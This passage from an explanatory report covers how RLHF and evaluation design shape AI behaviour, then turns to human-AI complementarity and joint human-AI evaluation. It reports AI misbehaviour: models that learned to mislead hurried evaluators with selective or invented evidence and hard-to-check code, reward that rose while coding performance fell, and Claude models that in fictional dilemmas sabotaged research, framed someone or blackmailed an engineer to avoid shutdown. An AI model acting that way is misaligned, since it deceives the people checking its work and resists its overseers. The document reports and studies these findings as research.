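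RLHF therefore does not always make models more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, adds that evidence on whether larger models are more sycophantic varies with the model family, the preference data and the test. Companies' private reward models may also differ from the public ones, so the 30% to 40% figure is not an estimate for today's leading chat models.

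Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it. Applying the penalty would require software that reliably distinguishes agreement from neutrality, and a model might learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

### Wrong answers that look right

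Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to notice. They had small language models answer questions about long passages and write programs, before and after reinforcement learning. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

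In one version of the reading task, the reward model had learned from people's earlier judgements of similar answers. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

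For programming, Wen and colleagues trained a model with an automatic reward designed to resemble human checking. Evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. After training, evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. An automatic check that covers too little can therefore mislead a model in the same way that a hurried evaluator can.

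Evaluators also became more confident in their mistaken approvals. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. If raters reward a confident tone, a model can learn to sound sure even when it is wrong. This makes over-reliance more likely, since people can correct only the errors they notice.

The models were tiny by current standards, and the time limits were strict. The experiment shows that standard training can produce this effect, but not how often current models mislead people who have more time or better tools.

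Replacing human judges with AI does not remove the problem. Guo and colleagues trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. They found that the reward could keep rising while programming performance fell, so they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 training steps.

### Tasks without a reliable check

AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero both learned from an easy and reliable check on every attempt, but many tasks have no such check. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because they were hard to mark, although software can check proofs written in a formal language. Writing is even harder to mark. For tasks without a reliable reward, the team used examples that people had helped to create and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

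The successes of models trained without human examples therefore don't show that human input limits a model learning to write a condolence letter or plan a patient's care. For those tasks, human judgement would likely be replaced by another model's judgement, which has its own errors.

Some answers also depend on people's values, which a model cannot learn by playing against itself, so developers still have to ask the right people. Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often decide which values data workers apply, so a model trained on "human preferences" may reflect the wishes of whoever paid for the labels.

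Human writing also protects variety. If developers repeatedly train new models on the unfiltered output of earlier ones, rare words, facts and styles can disappear, a process called model collapse. Suppose an expression occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and a model that reproduces this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The expression has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the successor can't learn it. If each new model trains only on 1,000 sentences from the one before, the expression has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds.

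Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents this loss, because the expression is always there to learn. AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero also learned from their own output, but the rules of Go and the answer checks added information about which attempts had succeeded. Model collapse is a danger when models train on generated text without such checks or fresh data to correct errors. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and electronic books. It did not deliberately add AI-generated text, but some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

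### Teaching principles and reasons

Human guidance can also improve a model's behaviour in situations its training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In separate dilemmas, a model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

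Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of these tests. The researchers then gave it further training on different sets of examples.

| Content of the extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI declines the harmful option in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| An AI declines and discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
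| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Examples of the right behaviour helped the model much less than examples that gave the reasons for it. The most efficient examples were those in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. Training on them improved the model's behaviour even when it had to act for itself, and led to the best results on a broader assessment of harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test can improve the test score without making the model safer elsewhere.

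Claude wrote most of this training text itself, guided by its constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why. Claude then rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without that final step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The experiment therefore supports giving a model explained principles, but it is not evidence that the model needs many answers written by people.

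The researchers also tried selecting the dilemma examples with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked worse than having a language model check that the AI had declined, probably because the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such dilemmas.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that principles can also change what a model learns from examples. They trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed.

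Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model trained with these methods, made no harmful choices in the same kind of test, but it could still behave badly in untested situations. The researchers also report that AI companies now use much more reinforcement learning based on outcomes, on a wider range of tasks. Safety training designed for conversations may not carry over to those tasks, as happened with Claude 4, whose safety training was almost entirely chats.

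## Training and testing models as partners

Developers usually train a model to give the best answer it can by itself, even if a person will make the final decision. Training it as a partner means aiming for the best result that the person and the model reach together. That result doesn't improve when the model is right about something the person would have got right anyway, and mistakes that the person will reliably correct don't harm it.

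### A less accurate algorithm that helps more

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea with a hiring game. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type (A to E, with five applicants of each). All the applicants who wanted to be engineers were good, so participants needed no help with them.

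A "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring everyone except type A. This was the most accurate rule based on personality alone, right about 19 of the 25 applicants. A "complementary" algorithm recommended rejecting both type A and type E. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so it was right about only 18. But two of those three were engineers, whom a sensible manager would hire whatever the algorithm recommended, and two of the remaining three type E applicants were bad.

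| Correct decisions | Predictive | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Following every recommendation | 76% | 72% |
| Hiring all engineers, otherwise following it | 84% | 88% |
| Participants' actual average | 76.2% | 81.6% |

The experiment had 1,083 participants, and those without an algorithm were right 69.5% of the time. People with the complementary algorithm achieved synergy, while people with the predictive algorithm were only as accurate as that algorithm alone.

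An ordinary designer maximises the result of following the recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess instead maximise the result of the decisions people make after seeing them:

team's result = result of people's own decisions + gain from the decisions that recommendations change

The game made this unusually easy because both the researchers and the participants had a chart showing how job and personality determined an applicant's quality. Participants also saw an explanation of their algorithm. Even so, 376 of the 961 people with an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

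McLaughlin and Spiess derive a cautious rule for employers who have only records of past decisions made without an algorithm and of how the applicants turned out. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the algorithm should recommend reversing a type of decision only when at least half of those decisions were wrong. Otherwise it should give no recommendation. The rule is safe if people are at least as likely to accept a recommendation when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if having the algorithm doesn't make their other decisions worse.

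In the hiring game, however, 53% of the type E applicants whom unaided participants rejected were good, so the cautious rule would have recommended hiring type E, the opposite of the complementary algorithm's advice. To find the best recommendations, the designer therefore needs to know which advice people will follow as well as which mistakes they make. An employer could find out by randomly assigning managers to different algorithms and keeping whichever recommendation works best for each kind of applicant.

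### Training a model together with a rule for consulting people

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had software learn from examples how to complement people. For each case, the training data contained its features, the right answer and an answer that a person had given. The software could either answer by itself or consult the person at a cost, c. In the simplest version, training maximises

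team's score = team's accuracy − c × share of cases on which it consults the person

The usual method is to train the model for accuracy first and then fit a rule for when to consult a person. Wilder and colleagues trained the model and the rule together. If the rule is likely to send a case to the person, the model's own mistake on it hardly affects the score, so training concentrates on the cases the model will have to handle. Joint training therefore changes which cases the model gets right, as well as how cases are divided, which is all that a rule added to a finished model can change.

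The researchers tested this on 4,000 galaxies that volunteers had classified and on 127 tissue slides that pathologists had checked for the spread of breast cancer. They measured a combined penalty for errors and consultations. For one family of models, joint training reduced this penalty by an average of 39% with the simplest galaxy model and about 9% with larger ones. On the cancer slides, the average reduction was at most about 5%.

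The pathologists made more than two thirds of their errors on just 10% of the slides. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of these difficult slides, and the jointly trained model on none. But the jointly trained model made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always got right. The net gain was only 2%. There were also only about 13 difficult slides, so the perfect score on them may be partly due to luck.

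Joint training helped most when the model was too simple to learn the whole task, or when a missed cancer counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. The benefit may shrink as models improve, because a stronger model doesn't have to give up as much accuracy on some cases to do well on others. The experiment also used answers that people had recorded without seeing the model's output, so they had no chance to over-rely on it.

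### Finding what a recommendation leaves out

A language model can also help someone who already has a recommendation by pointing out relevant facts that the recommendation doesn't reflect. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this. In their medical example, image software estimates a patient's risk of heart trouble from a chest X-ray, and the doctor also has a radiologist's written report. The language model receives both and lists findings from the report. Even an important finding is of little use if the estimate already reflects it.

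To train the model, the researchers first had a language model list the findings in past reports. They used these to estimate how well each combination of findings and recommendation predicted the outcome. Qwen3-8B then learned to imitate the smallest set of findings that most improved the decision in each past case. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it according to

value of findings = best achievable result with recommendation and findings − best achievable result with recommendation alone

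The model received no reward for findings that were not in the text. If no finding would have helped, it received the full reward for an empty list.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on content moderation with 232 online participants. Each participant judged 28 conversations with a chatbot as toxic or not, seven with each kind of help. Participants always saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group, and the researchers counted the majority view of all raters as the right answer.

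| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings from a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% |
| Another model's prediction of the right answer | 48.2% |

In theory the prediction contained the most useful information, but it didn't help people. Perhaps they could check a finding against the conversation but couldn't check a bare prediction, though the study did not test this. It shows augmentation, but 60.9% is still low for a yes-or-no question, and an organisation free to automate might do better by using the prediction directly.

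The method should reduce correlation neglect, because training does not reward the model for repeating evidence that the recommendation already reflects. The model may still repeat what the person knows, since training compares the findings with the recommendation and not with the person's own view. Guo and colleagues showed findings to two physicians, who mostly considered them relevant. But one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems, and the other thought the findings in one case might add nothing to the original prediction. Developers would have to retrain the model whenever the system making the recommendations changed substantially.

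### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

In a conversation, a model can find out what someone needs before it answers. Preference training can discourage this, because developers usually reward each reply on its own. A clarifying question leaves the task unfinished, so it can score lower than a complete-looking answer based on a wrong guess. Preference training can also encourage sycophancy.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) describe a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested, and its final program was still wrong after corrections. The model they had trained first asked about the user's requirements, and its program passed every test. Yet the ordinary model's first answer scored higher on a reward based on the helpfulness of single replies.

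Their training method, CollabLLM, rewards a reply for what happens later. Another language model plays the user, with a goal of its own, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average over several such continuations of

reward = success at the task − penalty for length + engagement

A language model scores engagement, and a penalty discourages long exchanges that waste the user's time. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computing required. Using the same three components without looking ahead worked less well.

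Wu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B. In tests with simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, while the original model, instructed to ask questions, solved 12.5%. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%.

In the user study, 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. People using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They also finished 15.6% faster than people using the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or 10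 out of 10, compared with 39% of those using the original model. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

The participants rated their own documents, so the study is better evidence of satisfaction and saved time than of better writing. It had no group that wrote without AI and no documents written by AI alone, so it does not measure augmentation or synergy. The Bloom trial shows that people can value a system that doesn't measurably improve the result they want.

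### Centaur evaluations

Most standard benchmarks would miss these differences because they test a model without a person. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together and receive a joint score. They argue that benchmarks direct research, so joint scores would encourage developers to build models that help people instead of replacing them.

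The project's website, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, sets out what such a test must specify. It has to define who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Performance, Y, depends on both computing and human time:

Y = f(K, L)

K is the computing budget, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and L is the number of minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the score for the person alone, and setting L to zero gives the score for the AI alone. These invented results for two models with the same computing budget show why the extra measurements matter:

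| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 82% | 85% |
| 20 minutes | 83% | 87% |

A conventional benchmark would rank Model A first, but Model B is better for anyone who can spend ten minutes working with it. Each of those minutes adds 1 percentage point to Model B's score, and each of the next ten adds 0.2 points, so a company can judge when more human time stops being worthwhile.

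A joint score does not by itself reward complementarity, because developers can also raise it by improving how the AI performs on its own. In ChatBench, for instance, people scored higher with the stronger model but did not achieve synergy with it. Separate scores for the person and the AI are therefore still needed. The Stanford lab is still preparing its own evaluations, so nobody can yet tell whether they would change what developers build.

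### Cost, variation and ageing results

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal and responds to objections. The most obvious objection is cost, since a developer can run an automated benchmark on every version of a model but would have to recruit and pay people for each joint test. Another is that results would be noisy because people differ in skill and motivation.

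The two problems are connected, because noisier results require more participants. Individual scores in the hiring game had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a test comparing two models would need about 660 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, but only about 110 per model for a 5-point difference. Participants earned about $3.60 each on average, so even the larger test would cost less than $5,000 in pay, though the same test with doctors would cost far more.

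Kulveit and colleagues propose reducing the cost by testing in three stages. Developers would test every version of a model alone, use simulated users to improve how it collaborates, and test with real people mainly when a system is close to release. Wu and colleagues took a similar approach with CollabLLM. Simulated users suit only the early stages, because they probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and diversity.

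To deal with variation between participants, researchers can test each person under several conditions and record their skill at working with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann found to be distinct from their ability when working alone. Kulveit and colleagues add that variation can be part of the test, since a good partner should adapt to different users. These approaches work well for common tasks with many available participants, but less well for rare specialisms.

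The objection that results age quickly as developers replace their models is harder to answer. The Stanford lab points out that conventional benchmarks age too, because they stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest permanent competitions to which researchers could keep adding new models. Companies can also compare versions in products already in use. These measures would keep the evidence current, but they wouldn't make an old score apply to a new model. Lessons about design may last longer, such as the advice to concentrate help where people make mistakes, which doesn't depend on a particular model, although the size of the benefit does.

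### Control, learning, workload and other people

Human-centred evaluation also measures how the work affects people. Kulveit and colleagues outline a trial in which programmers fix real problems in open-source software. It would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. The researchers would record the quality and speed of the work, and whether people accepted good suggestions and overrode bad ones.

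The programmers would also solve new problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything. The people who worked alone are an important comparison because they would learn from practice too. Detecting a gradual loss of skill would require testing people again after months of using AI.

Questionnaires can measure whether users feel in control, but that feeling may be mistaken. In the dermatology experiment by Furby and colleagues, for example, most of the clinicians' changes had no effect on the model's diagnosis. A test of control should therefore also check whether users' instructions and corrections have the intended effect.

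Workload includes mental effort as well as time, since ten minutes of checking a model's work may be more tiring than twenty minutes of writing. Established questionnaires measure mental effort, but they are hard to use in a large public competition. Developers might try to infer effort from usage records, such as how often people rewrite a request. Kulveit and colleagues warn that developers must confirm that such a signal measures what they think it does before training a model to improve it.

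Their proposed measures cover the task, the user and the quality of the collaboration, but not the effects on anyone else. Ziems and colleagues point out that software for writing clinical notes can affect patients' families, insurers and hospital administrators as well as patients. A trial that measured only the doctor's speed and satisfaction could miss an error that later led an insurer to refuse a claim. To find such errors, researchers could ask patients to check their notes, and then track the patients' care and claims.

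Whether better teamwork is desirable also depends on its effects on other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that safety researchers already evaluate people and AI together when they test whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon. A large joint gain in such a test is a reason to restrict the model.
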